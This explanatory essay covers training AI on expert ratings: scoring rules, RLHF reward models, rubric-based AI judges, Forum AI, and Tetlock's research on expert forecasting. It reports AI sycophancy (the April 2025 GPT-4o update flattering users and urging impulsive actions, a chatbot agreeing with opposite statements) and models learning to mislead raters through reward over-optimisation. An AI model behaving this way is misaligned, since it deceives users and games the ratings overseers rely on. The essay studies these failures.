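# Expert ratings as a training signal for AI wisdom and good judgment

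## What does it mean to train an AI on expert ratings of its judgment?

An expert rating is a score or preference that a qualified person gives to an AI system's output. Developers use these ratings to measure how good a system is. They can also train on them by adjusting the system so that its answers earn higher scores. Training on expert ratings is most useful for questions of judgment, where someone must decide what to believe or do even though the evidence is incomplete and no rule settles the matter. Developers often have no other way to grade answers to these questions.

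Suppose an investor asks an AI adviser for the probability that a coalition government will fall within six months, and the founder of a software company asks it whether to accept an offer to buy her company. Both requests call for judgment, but only the investor's has a ground truth, an independent fact against which anyone can later check the answer.

### Marking the forecast

In six months the government will have fallen or it won't have. The usual way to mark a probability against an event like that comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the distance between the two. In the version most people now use, the score is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for both outcomes,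 which doubles every figure.)

Suppose the adviser's real estimate is 70%. The table below shows whether it could improve its score by sounding surer than that. The last column weights the two possible scores by the 70% estimate.

| Probability stated | Score if the government falls | Score if it survives | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
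| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

An adviser gets the best expected score by stating their real estimate. If that estimate is p and the adviser states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and q affects only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p.

Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and event, rather than its square, an honest forecast of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a false forecast of 100% receives only 0.30. Training on that rule would teach the adviser to claim certainty whenever it thought one outcome more likely. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,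 where S(P, Q) is the expected reward from stating P when one's real belief is Q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. Brier's score, with its sign flipped so that higher is better, is strictly proper.

Brier's reason for wanting such a rule is also good advice for anyone who trains a model. Weather forecasters had learned to game the scoring system, and Brier held that a good one "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this standard was difficult or impossible to meet in general, but probability forecasts seemed to him to be a case where it could be met.

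One forecast tells us little, because a government given a 70% chance of falling can survive even if the forecast was sensible. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster, who could tell wet days from dry ones to some extent, scored 0.19.

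### Marking the advice

Suppose the adviser recommends that the founder sell her company, and she does. Three years later, the buyer has shut down the product, half her old staff have left, and she has money, free time and some regrets. Her accountant and her former employees may well disagree about whether the advice was good, without either being wrong about the facts.

Nobody gets to see how the company would have done if she had kept running it, either. It might have gone bankrupt within the year. If she follows the advice, it determines which of the two futures anyone will observe. The investor's request doesn't have this problem, because the adviser's forecast has little effect on the government, and people will see what happens whatever the forecast was.

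Her goals also complicate the decision. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons a problem can be hard to solve by calculation, and at least two apply here. The values at stake (security for her family, loyalty to staff, the pleasure of the work) can't be measured on one scale. The sale may also change what she wants, so in three years she may judge the decision by different preferences from those she had when she made it.

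A good answer to her therefore takes wisdom, meaning good judgment that also covers which aims matter, whose interests count and where one's knowledge ends. This is a working definition, and psychologists have others. Johnson and colleagues describe five theories of wisdom and two attempts at a consensus. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life, while the Wise Reasoning Model emphasizes intellectual humility and seeking out other viewpoints. A panel using the Berlin model to score the founder's answer would look for knowledge of how people fare after selling a company. A panel using the Wise Reasoning Model would look for whether the answer admits what it doesn't know and asks what her co-founder thinks. Experts therefore can't yet follow the instruction "rate how wise this is" in the same way.

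The border between the two requests is also blurry. If the investor's question covered ten years instead of six months, it would still have an answer key in principle, but the key would arrive too late to train on. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that beyond about a year, developers will have no ground-truth data and must rely on human feedback. It suggests training on feedback from policy analysts, AI strategy researchers and superforecasters (people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments). A later Forethought essay, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, puts conceptual work in the same category, since it is hard to tell whether an explanation is "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". Parts of the founder's question, however, do have answer keys. Outcome-based training, which rewards a model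 according to what later happened, can use a forecast of whether her largest customer will renew in March, but that still leaves the choice between selling and keeping.

### From an expert's choice to a trained model

Approval training is any training that rewards a model for outputs that raters, or a model of them, score highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. A developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions, collects people's preferences among its answers, fits a reward model to those preferences, and optimises the language model against the reward model. The recipe doesn't depend on who the people are, so the developer can use experts.

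The developer first asks the model the founder's question several times, getting different answers because generation is partly random. Answer A recommends selling and explains the tax position. Answer B calls the price low for a company growing at her rate and asks what she would do afterwards. Lambert notes that the answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one, since each family of models has its own patterns and faults.

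An expert then reads the answers. She could score each from 1 to 5, but she usually chooses between two. Some interfaces also record how strongly she prefers one. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale for this, but kept only which answer she preferred for training. The training data then doesn't show whether she chose B because it was slightly better or because A was dangerous. The choice is also purely relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer may be wrong, as long as the other looked worse.

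Next comes the reward model, a model that the developer trains to predict raters' scores and that then stands in for the raters. It reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, r. The usual way to connect those numbers to choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(expert prefers B to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% probability that the expert picks B. The probability rises to 73% if B scores one point higher and 88% if it scores two points higher. Fitting adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the experts' actual choices. The penalty for each pair is −log P(the expert's choice), so if the expert picked B, the penalty is 0.31 when the reward model scored B one point higher and 1.31 when it scored B one point lower.

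The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a hundred to every score changes nothing, and no particular score means "good enough to give to a founder". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

That penalty is the logarithmic score, another of the proper scoring rules that Gneiting and Raftery review. The reward model is thus trained as a forecaster of which answer the expert will pick. The expert's actual pick is the ground truth, and the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its real probability.

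In the last stage, which no longer involves the experts, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so the algorithm maximises roughly the average of r minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In one popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes a batch of answers to the same question, and each answer is weighted by how far it scores above or below the batch average. Coarse ratings waste some of these batches, because the model learns nothing when every answer gets the same mark. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pass-or-fail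 mark and a model that passes one time in ten. In a batch of eight, all the marks are the same 43% of the time.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Because expert time is scarce, much current work replaces the fitted reward model with a written rubric and a second AI model that applies it, which takes less of the experts' time. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, had experts grade about 100 examples from 0 to 2 and explain their grades. The explanations became a rubric with four weighted criteria. A judge model, which stays fixed during training, scores every new output from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and the weighted total becomes part of the reward. With 79,000 training questions and eight outputs for each, the judge scores about 630,000 outputs using a rubric based on those 100 expert-graded examples.

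Their task, rewriting search queries so that the right documents come up, was modest and allowed two safeguards. They checked the judge's scores against expert grades before training, and they combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. Scores for the founder's adviser could also be checked against expert grades, but there is no equivalent automatic measure for its advice.

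Other methods involve experts less directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted items for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer in the dataset. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, people contribute only written principles, and an AI model uses one to choose between two answers.

Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges for evaluation, works more extensively with its experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes several hundred hours of expert interviews, which staff turn into written standards. A mostly separate group of experts uses those standards to label model outputs, and engineers refine an AI judge until it reproduces the labels. A developer could use the judge's scores as a training reward.

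The company first measures reliability, which is how far raters agree with one another, or with themselves on another day. Its experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 when rating whether AI answers about the news were neutral, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it doesn't establish validity, which is how far ratings track the quality they are meant to measure. Goldfarb and colleagues revise a standard when experts keep disagreeing about it. Revision can raise agreement by making the standard clearer, or by narrowing it to leave out whatever was hard to judge, and alpha alone doesn't show which happened.

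### Quality, rating and prediction

An answer to the founder has some real quality, even if it is hard to pin down. An expert rates the answer, and the reward model or AI judge predicts that rating. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) label the quality R*, the rating R^human and the prediction R^train. They observe that the rating inherits the weaknesses of the people who give it, and that the prediction inherits the weaknesses of the rating. Anything that goes wrong in training on expert ratings is a gap between two of these three.

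In one of their tasks, students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct. A full set of tests established the truth, and a crude automatic check imitated the students. The check correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). The truth correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. The check was close to ideal as an imitation of the students, which is all that the first two figures measure.

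Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them, starts when ratings don't match quality. If the founder has already decided to sell and does the rating herself, she will rate Answer A higher whatever its merits. An outside expert has less at stake, but one who made a fortune by selling early may have the same bias for a different reason.

A model's predictions of expert ratings can differ widely from the experts' actual ratings, even when the experts have sound judgment. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked leading AI models to compare sections of published academic papers with versions written by AI models. The AI judges preferred the AI-written version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. Rubrics fitted to examples of good human writing reversed the preference. The experiment assumes that the published section was better, which won't be true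 for every paper, but a judge with such a strong preference for AI writing is a poor substitute for a panel of experts who don't share it.

Training can widen the remaining gap, between real quality and predicted rating, because the optimiser receives only the prediction. With enough training, the predicted rating can rise while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues could check for this because they had R*, which they say typically comes from expert evaluators working without a time limit. That standard is reasonable for reading comprehension. In the founder's case, however, the rating is already the expert's considered view, so using that view as R* would assume that the expert's judgment is right, which is the point in dispute.

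For requests like the investor's, a developer can eventually collect all three measures: the reward model's predictions, the experts' ratings of the forecasts and, once enough governments have survived or fallen, the forecasts' Brier scores. For requests like the founder's, the developer can hold back some expert ratings and test how well the reward model predicts them, but there is no such test for the other two gaps.

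## Why use experts rather than ordinary users?

If no event will show whether the founder got good advice, a person has to grade it, and the developer must choose that person. In his 2024 Forethought essay on how AI could help people form accurate beliefs, Lukas Finnveden comes to the idea of expert graders through forecasting, where developers seem to need them least.

### Three forecasting horizons

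Finnveden sorts forecasts by how long a developer must wait for the answer. The wait is shortest for questions about the next day's newspaper, such as whether it will report a resignation from the coalition cabinet. No expert rater is needed for these, because one AI system can write the questions in bulk, another can forecast the answers, and a third can read the next day's paper and grade the forecasts. Finnveden expects this process to produce so much data that models will learn rules of thumb nobody could put into words.

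The investor's six-month question falls in the middle range, from one to twelve months. AI systems can still write and grade these questions, but the answers arrive slowly, and Finnveden doubts there will be enough of them to teach a model by repetition alone. He would instead compare ways of reasoning. One copy of the model might start from how often coalitions of this kind collapse, and another from the two or three past crises that seem most similar. The developer checks that each copy reasons as instructed, waits for the results, and trains the model on the reasoning that did better.

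Finnveden falls back on human feedback for forecasts more than a year out, because there are no outcomes to train on, but his raters wouldn't have to go by instinct. He wants to use the middle range of forecasts as a "lab" for learning which kinds of argument and human-AI exchange tend to produce accurate forecasts. If forecasts built on historical analogies do badly at six months, raters can learn to mark down a ten-year forecast built the same way. Raters can only apply lessons they understand, so a 100,000-word prompt that improves scores for unknown reasons wouldn't help them.

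The plan depends on the same habits of reasoning working for both short-range and long-range predictions, and some probably won't. "Assume the current trend continues" may be a good rule for the next six months but a poor one for the next thirty years. A lab with only short-range results can't tell which habits will also work over the long range.

Finnveden suggests a way to get long-range results early. A developer could train a model only on text written more than 30 years ago, then check its ten-year forecasts against what happened. His impression is that even a small version of this is "surprisingly annoying" in practice, because it is hard to establish when a web page was written, and an article updated later can reveal the outcome. Human feedback is therefore unavoidable for forecasts beyond a year only until someone builds good models of this kind. The founder's question would still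 require human feedback, because past events can't show what she ought to value.

Finnveden also wants to use the lab to test the raters. A team would make AI advisers as subtly misleading as it could, then check whether the people they advised noticed or ended up with terrible forecasts. He says that if people don't notice, we should assume an AI system with its own aims could also mislead us about long-range questions.

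Finnveden also warns against projects that rely on human knowledge, because methods that exploit growing computing power tend to overtake them (AI researchers call this "the bitter lesson"). Training on expert ratings relies heavily on human knowledge, but he still lists it. This is partly because models have already learned a fair amount about policy and geopolitics from their training data, and he expects some of the benefit to come from drawing that knowledge out. If he is right, a developer might need fewer ratings than it would to teach the subject from scratch.

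### Collecting judgments early

In its 2026 essay on automated research, Forethought gives a reason to start collecting ratings now. It expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building AI tools. The steps that still need people would then take a disproportionate share of the time, since a panel of experts wouldn't deliberate any faster. Anyone who expects to need "human judgements about what wise decisions look like" could gather them now, before the other work speeds up.

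Expert ratings of particular AI answers would become outdated quickly, because criticism of one model's habits offers little guidance about its successor's. Expert judgments about people's decisions, such as whether a real founder should have taken an offer given what she knew at the time, should stay useful longer because they don't depend on any model.

Forethought warns that human judgment may not be safe to train on, because rewarding what people find helpful could easily make a model persuasive instead. Experts are worth their extra cost only if they are less likely than ordinary users to favor an answer just because it is persuasive.

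### Forum AI

Forum AI, the company described in the previous section that turns expert interviews into AI judges, is built on the belief that experts have this advantage. Campbell Brown, a former news anchor who later ran news at Meta, founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI safety there. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported a network of more than 500 experts, including Larry Summers, a Treasury Secretary under a Democratic president; Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican House Speaker; and the historian Niall Ferguson.

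Forum AI's *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* criticizes the usual practice of paying thousands of contract workers to label answers quickly. It accepts that this works for technical tasks, but says that a junior psychologist with a side job will evaluate mental health advice differently from a researcher who has studied adolescents for decades. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives a better example, an answer about nuclear negotiations with Iran that should present the strongest version of each side's case. A rater who has never heard the strongest argument for one side won't notice that the answer leaves it out.

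In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises the company, describes the answers it is looking for. A good answer is open about gaps in knowledge, presents the best case for each side when an issue is contested, and takes a clear position when the evidence is overwhelming. Raters need knowledge of the subject to apply that standard, because they have to know which issues are really contested.

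The company also claims that its experts collectively reason better than current AI systems about hard political questions, so their ratings can teach a model something. It bases this claim on experts' tacit knowledge and their sense of which sources to trust, but cites no test that directly compares experts with AI systems. It contrasts the experts with models that learn to predict plausible text, but the chatbots it evaluates have also been trained with rewards after that first stage.

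Forum AI's other safeguard is reputation. It uses no anonymous raters, and says that experts with decades of public standing are harder to pressure or capture. This is plausible for judgments that an expert signs, but weaker for an AI judge's verdicts, since no single verdict need embarrass any particular expert. The company concedes in *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* that its AI judges aim at the central tendency of expert opinion, and says it sends the hardest calls to a bipartisan panel and its own leadership.

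Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the May 2026 announcement of a benchmark for news questions, reports that the company's judges agree with the expert consensus 86% of the time. Brown's stated aim is about 90%, according to Developments Today's *Campbell Brown wants AI’s information layer judged by experts, not engagement metrics*. Both numbers are the company's own, and a raw percentage overstates how well a judge matches the experts when most answers pass. Almost a quarter of the answers in the benchmark failed its neutrality check, and two graders who each failed a quarter of answers at random would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If the company measured agreement on a similar mix, 86% is a decent result, equal to about 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a little below the 0.72 that its experts reached with one another on neutrality.

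The benchmark tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 3,136 prompts. News coverage focused on the 90% of election answers that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, adds that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. So at least 54% failed only on bias or sourcing, where the verdict depends on standards that Forum AI drew up with its experts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to review the underlying data, and the other three developers didn't comment. Neither Bloomberg nor Axios reported an outside check of whether the judges agreed with the experts.

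Forum AI says that AI companies shouldn't evaluate their own models, but it has commercial interests too. It charges a monthly fee for evaluations and offers AI companies training data, and Axios reported that the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company, had invested in it. Some of its experts are paid, some hold equity, and some joined because they saw a branding opportunity in having popular chatbots cite them. If a developer trained a model on Forum AI's judges and Forum AI then tested the model with the same judges, the score would go up whether or not the answers had improved.

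One of Forum AI's tests shows what an expert panel can add. Forum AI gave each chatbot the statement "voter ID laws protect democracy" and, separately, "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. A user who typed in only one of them would have seen the chatbot agree, and might well have given it a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It believes that this and its other changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

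Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some of the company's own expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the model, which it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and that night OpenAI changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

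The users' approval was weaker evidence than it must have looked, because thumbs ratings had helped train the model and were also among the measures in the trial. If users tend to reward agreement, a model that has learned to agree will do well in a trial that measures user approval.

The testers did only slightly better. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and training on those testers' ratings might have produced a model with a different tone that agreed with users just as readily. The testers were also experienced model designers, whose expertise was in how OpenAI wanted its models to behave, not in counselling or other subjects users ask about. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about models that turned out fine, so it is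 hard to know how much weight one such warning deserved.

OpenAI first responded to the sycophancy problem in GPT‑4o by looking for better feedback from users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. For some questions, long-term feedback may be a real alternative to expert ratings. The founder's opinion of the advice three years after the sale would be more informative than her thumbs-up on the day she received it, though the model that gave it would be long out of date by then. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative warnings even when user trials look good, and it later had clinicians rate ChatGPT's answers to people in distress.

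### What users reward

Several experiments have since tested whether people rate flattering answers more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. The gap was the same for hypothetical situations and live conversations. Participants also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and integrity.

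People tend to prefer sycophantic AI even when they can compare it with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up doesn't record why the person gave it, so a developer who trains on it may reward making users feel understood while believing that they are rewarding good advice.

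Users respond less well to outright flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people evaluated answers about personal and work conflicts, written at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". The mid-level answers, which supported the person but kept some balance, seemed warmest, and in most conditions perceived warmth fell once the answers became openly sycophantic. One participant in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an AI system that always agrees to a "yes man", whom people tend not to take seriously.

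*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared personas on everyday tasks. Participants were most satisfied with the ordinary baseline assistant and trusted it most, ahead of both sycophantic versions. The objective persona did badly, averaging 3.76 for satisfaction against the baseline's 4.41. Participants also rated it less respectful than any of the others, and they seem to have disliked plain speaking more than they enjoyed flattery.

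Developers' existing ratings fit this milder account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large datasets of human preferences between AI answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the biggest margins often occurred where agreeing with the person was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement varied with the topic, how the collectors asked for ratings, and whether the person's claim was true.

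Users mostly reward agreement that doesn't look like flattery. Training a model on their ratings would tend to make it accept the user's version of events in a measured, sympathetic tone rather than gush. An expert rater is therefore useful only if she can spot this subtler kind of agreement.

### What trained raters notice

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues tested this on emotional support in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models checked nearly 9,000 answers for nine behaviours in three groups: soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation), and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of what happened or with their moral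 verdict on the people involved).

The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default, but the friend reframed less and endorsed more, while the therapist did the opposite. The friend endorsed the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, usually without intensifying the emotion.

Ninety-four American adults then each read one post with its three answers. They rated the friend 2.87 for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73, differences too small to distinguish from chance. They also looked for the nine behaviours using a simplified version of the checklist. Two raters from a university counselling programme had already coded 60 of these answers independently, and both had marked a form of endorsement in 30 instances. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of those 30, or 60%, with a margin of error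 from 42% to 75%.

The lay raters were reading about strangers' troubles and had no stake in the answers, yet they missed much of the endorsement in them. Asking disinterested people would be a cheap way to avoid the bias of users who like to hear they are right, but Chi and colleagues' results suggest that those people would also need training.

It is less clear how much training helps. The 30 instances include only cases where both trained raters agreed, which leaves out the many cases where the experts disagreed (see the agreement figures below). As with the figure for Forum AI's experts, 0 is roughly chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the last row uses a slightly different statistic.

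| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained rater with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Lay average with the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Individual lay raters hardly agreed about endorsement. But when Chi and colleagues averaged about three of them per answer, the result agreed with the trained raters' average (0.41) about as well as the trained raters agreed with each other (0.40). Averaging cancels out some individual error, so the comparison favors the lay group. Even so, it suggests that a larger crowd with a good checklist might close part of the gap for less money. With only two trained raters and 60 answers, the true value of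 the 0.40 figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

The two AI judges tracked the trained raters' average fairly well on all three groups of behaviour. This is evidence from outside Forum AI that a model can apply a trained person's checklist at scale, at least for behaviours this specific.

Endorsement is sometimes appropriate. Someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that they are right to be angry. Chi and colleagues measured how often the model endorsed people's views but did not follow up on whether anyone was worse off for it. The trained raters also did not say which answers they thought were better overall, so they might have found the friend and the therapist equally helpful, as the lay raters did. A developer who asks experts only which answer they prefer could miss the same behaviour that users miss, and would do better to ask them specifically about endorsement.

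## How good is the judgment of the experts themselves?

An expert can tell that an AI adviser is flattering someone without knowing what that person should do. Grading the advice itself is harder, because the expert needs her own view of what is likely to happen. She needs one to judge whether 70% was a sensible forecast that a coalition would fall, or whether a founder should sell the company. A model trained on her ratings will learn that view, including any mistakes in it.

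### Tetlock's study

Much of what people believe about experts' forecasts comes from one study. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, collected forecasts from the mid-1980s to 2003 and published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". They were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, typically with a doctorate and about 12 years in their field. Many were wary of having their forecasts scored, so Tetlock promised them anonymity.

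He also asked them what good political judgment was. In the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he reports that a disconcerting number could say only that they knew it when they saw it, and many of the others gave definitions that contradicted one another. He settled on two tests of his own. Good judges should "get it right", meaning their beliefs match events, and should revise those beliefs sensibly when events contradict them.

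Most of the questions offered three possible futures: more of something, less of it, or roughly the same. The review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Each expert divided ten points among the three. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. He compared the experts with an imaginary dart-throwing chimp that gave each future a one-in-three chance.

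No expert can beat the chimp on calibration. Exactly one of the three futures comes true on each question, so a third of all the listed futures happen, and a chimp that gives each one 33% is perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster in Brier's example who always said 30%. This may be why accounts of the result differ. Louis Menand's *New Yorker* review, excerpted in *Chimps (with training) Better at Forecasting* (2005), reports that the experts were worse calibrated than if they had given every future equal odds. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in an essay for Cato Unbound (2011), say that the average expert's forecasts were slightly more accurate than random guessing.

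Accounts also differ on the number of forecasts. Gardner and Tetlock give 28,000, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give about 29,000 in *Forecasting Tournaments*, and the book's reviewers give 82,361. The largest number probably counts every probability separately. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) calls the 82,361 "probability estimates", and a question with three possible outcomes produces three of those. Dividing by three gives about 27,450.

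Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the main finding was overconfidence. When experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On Brier's scale, these forecasts score an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time.

A rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models did much better. But the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were far worse than random guessing. People who cite the study against experts rarely mention the students, but they may be the most relevant comparison in the book for a developer choosing between expert raters and ordinary users.

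Experts in Tetlock's study did no better inside their own field than outside it. Tetlock called the experts forecasting outside their field "dilettantes", which has misled many readers into thinking that amateurs matched the professionals. In a review of the book, LeCompte adds that specialists overpredicted rare events even more than the dilettantes did. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that knowledge stops improving forecasts at around the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing after that. A developer may therefore gain little by having the leading scholar of that country's coalitions rate the investor's forecast.

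Forecasters who were more prominent in the media tended to be more overconfident. Tetlock explains this by suggesting that a television producer would rather book a guest who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia than one who describes the pressures on both sides and thinks that probably nothing much will change. This is a problem for Forum AI, which treats its experts' public standing as a safeguard, because a reputation isn't evidence that someone's forecasts are good.

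### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts were consistently better forecasters than others. The difference lay in how they thought and had little to do with their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms for the two types: hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many small things and distrust grand theories. When explaining a forecast, hedgehogs tended to say "moreover", while foxes said "however". Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

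The two types also reacted differently to being wrong. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory of the coalition, which gives the government a 90% chance of surviving. If her theory is wrong, she thinks the chance is 50%. Then the government falls. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, her confidence in the theory should drop to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

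which is a fall of 36 points. Tetlock found that after a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the distance that the rule required and hedgehogs only 19%. Here the fox would lose 21 points and the hedgehog 7. If the government had survived, the rule would have allowed her a gain of about 8 points. After a correct forecast hedgehogs took 80% of what was due to them, or 6 points here, and foxes 60%. So a hedgehog who is wrong as often as she is right ends up almost as confident as she began.

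Experts whose forecasts had been wrong said that they were off only on timing, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe. Few of them accepted the "almost happened" excuse from their rivals. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defenses, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes.

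Foxes, the more open-minded experts, were also the most prone to overestimate how likely a detailed story was, which matters for anyone who will be reading fluent AI answers all day. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then had them assign probabilities to a complete set of detailed stories about how it might or might not happen, involving separatist election wins, referendum results and economic downturns. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 for all the experts and 2.09 for the foxes. Each story seemed likelier once the experts had imagined it. When Tetlock made them scale their probabilities to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

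### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging many forecasts helped both types, but it helped hedgehogs more because they make big mistakes in opposite directions, which cancel out. The average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average.

With squared-error scores, the score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, so the gain from averaging is that variance. Suppose two hedgehogs put the chance of the coalition's fall at 10% and 90%, and it does fall. They score 0.81 and 0.01, an average of 0.41. Their average forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. The improvement of 0.16 is the variance of their two forecasts. When experts all lean the same way, their forecasts vary little, and averaging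 does not remove the error they share.

Tschoegl, who used to forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, thinks hedgehogs are useful for this reason. He and Armstrong suggest averaging the forecasts of four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. They warn against having the six talk it over without a formal method, because unstructured groups become more confident but no more accurate. A developer who wants a panel's judgment should therefore collect the ratings separately before any discussion.

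### Were the questions too hard?

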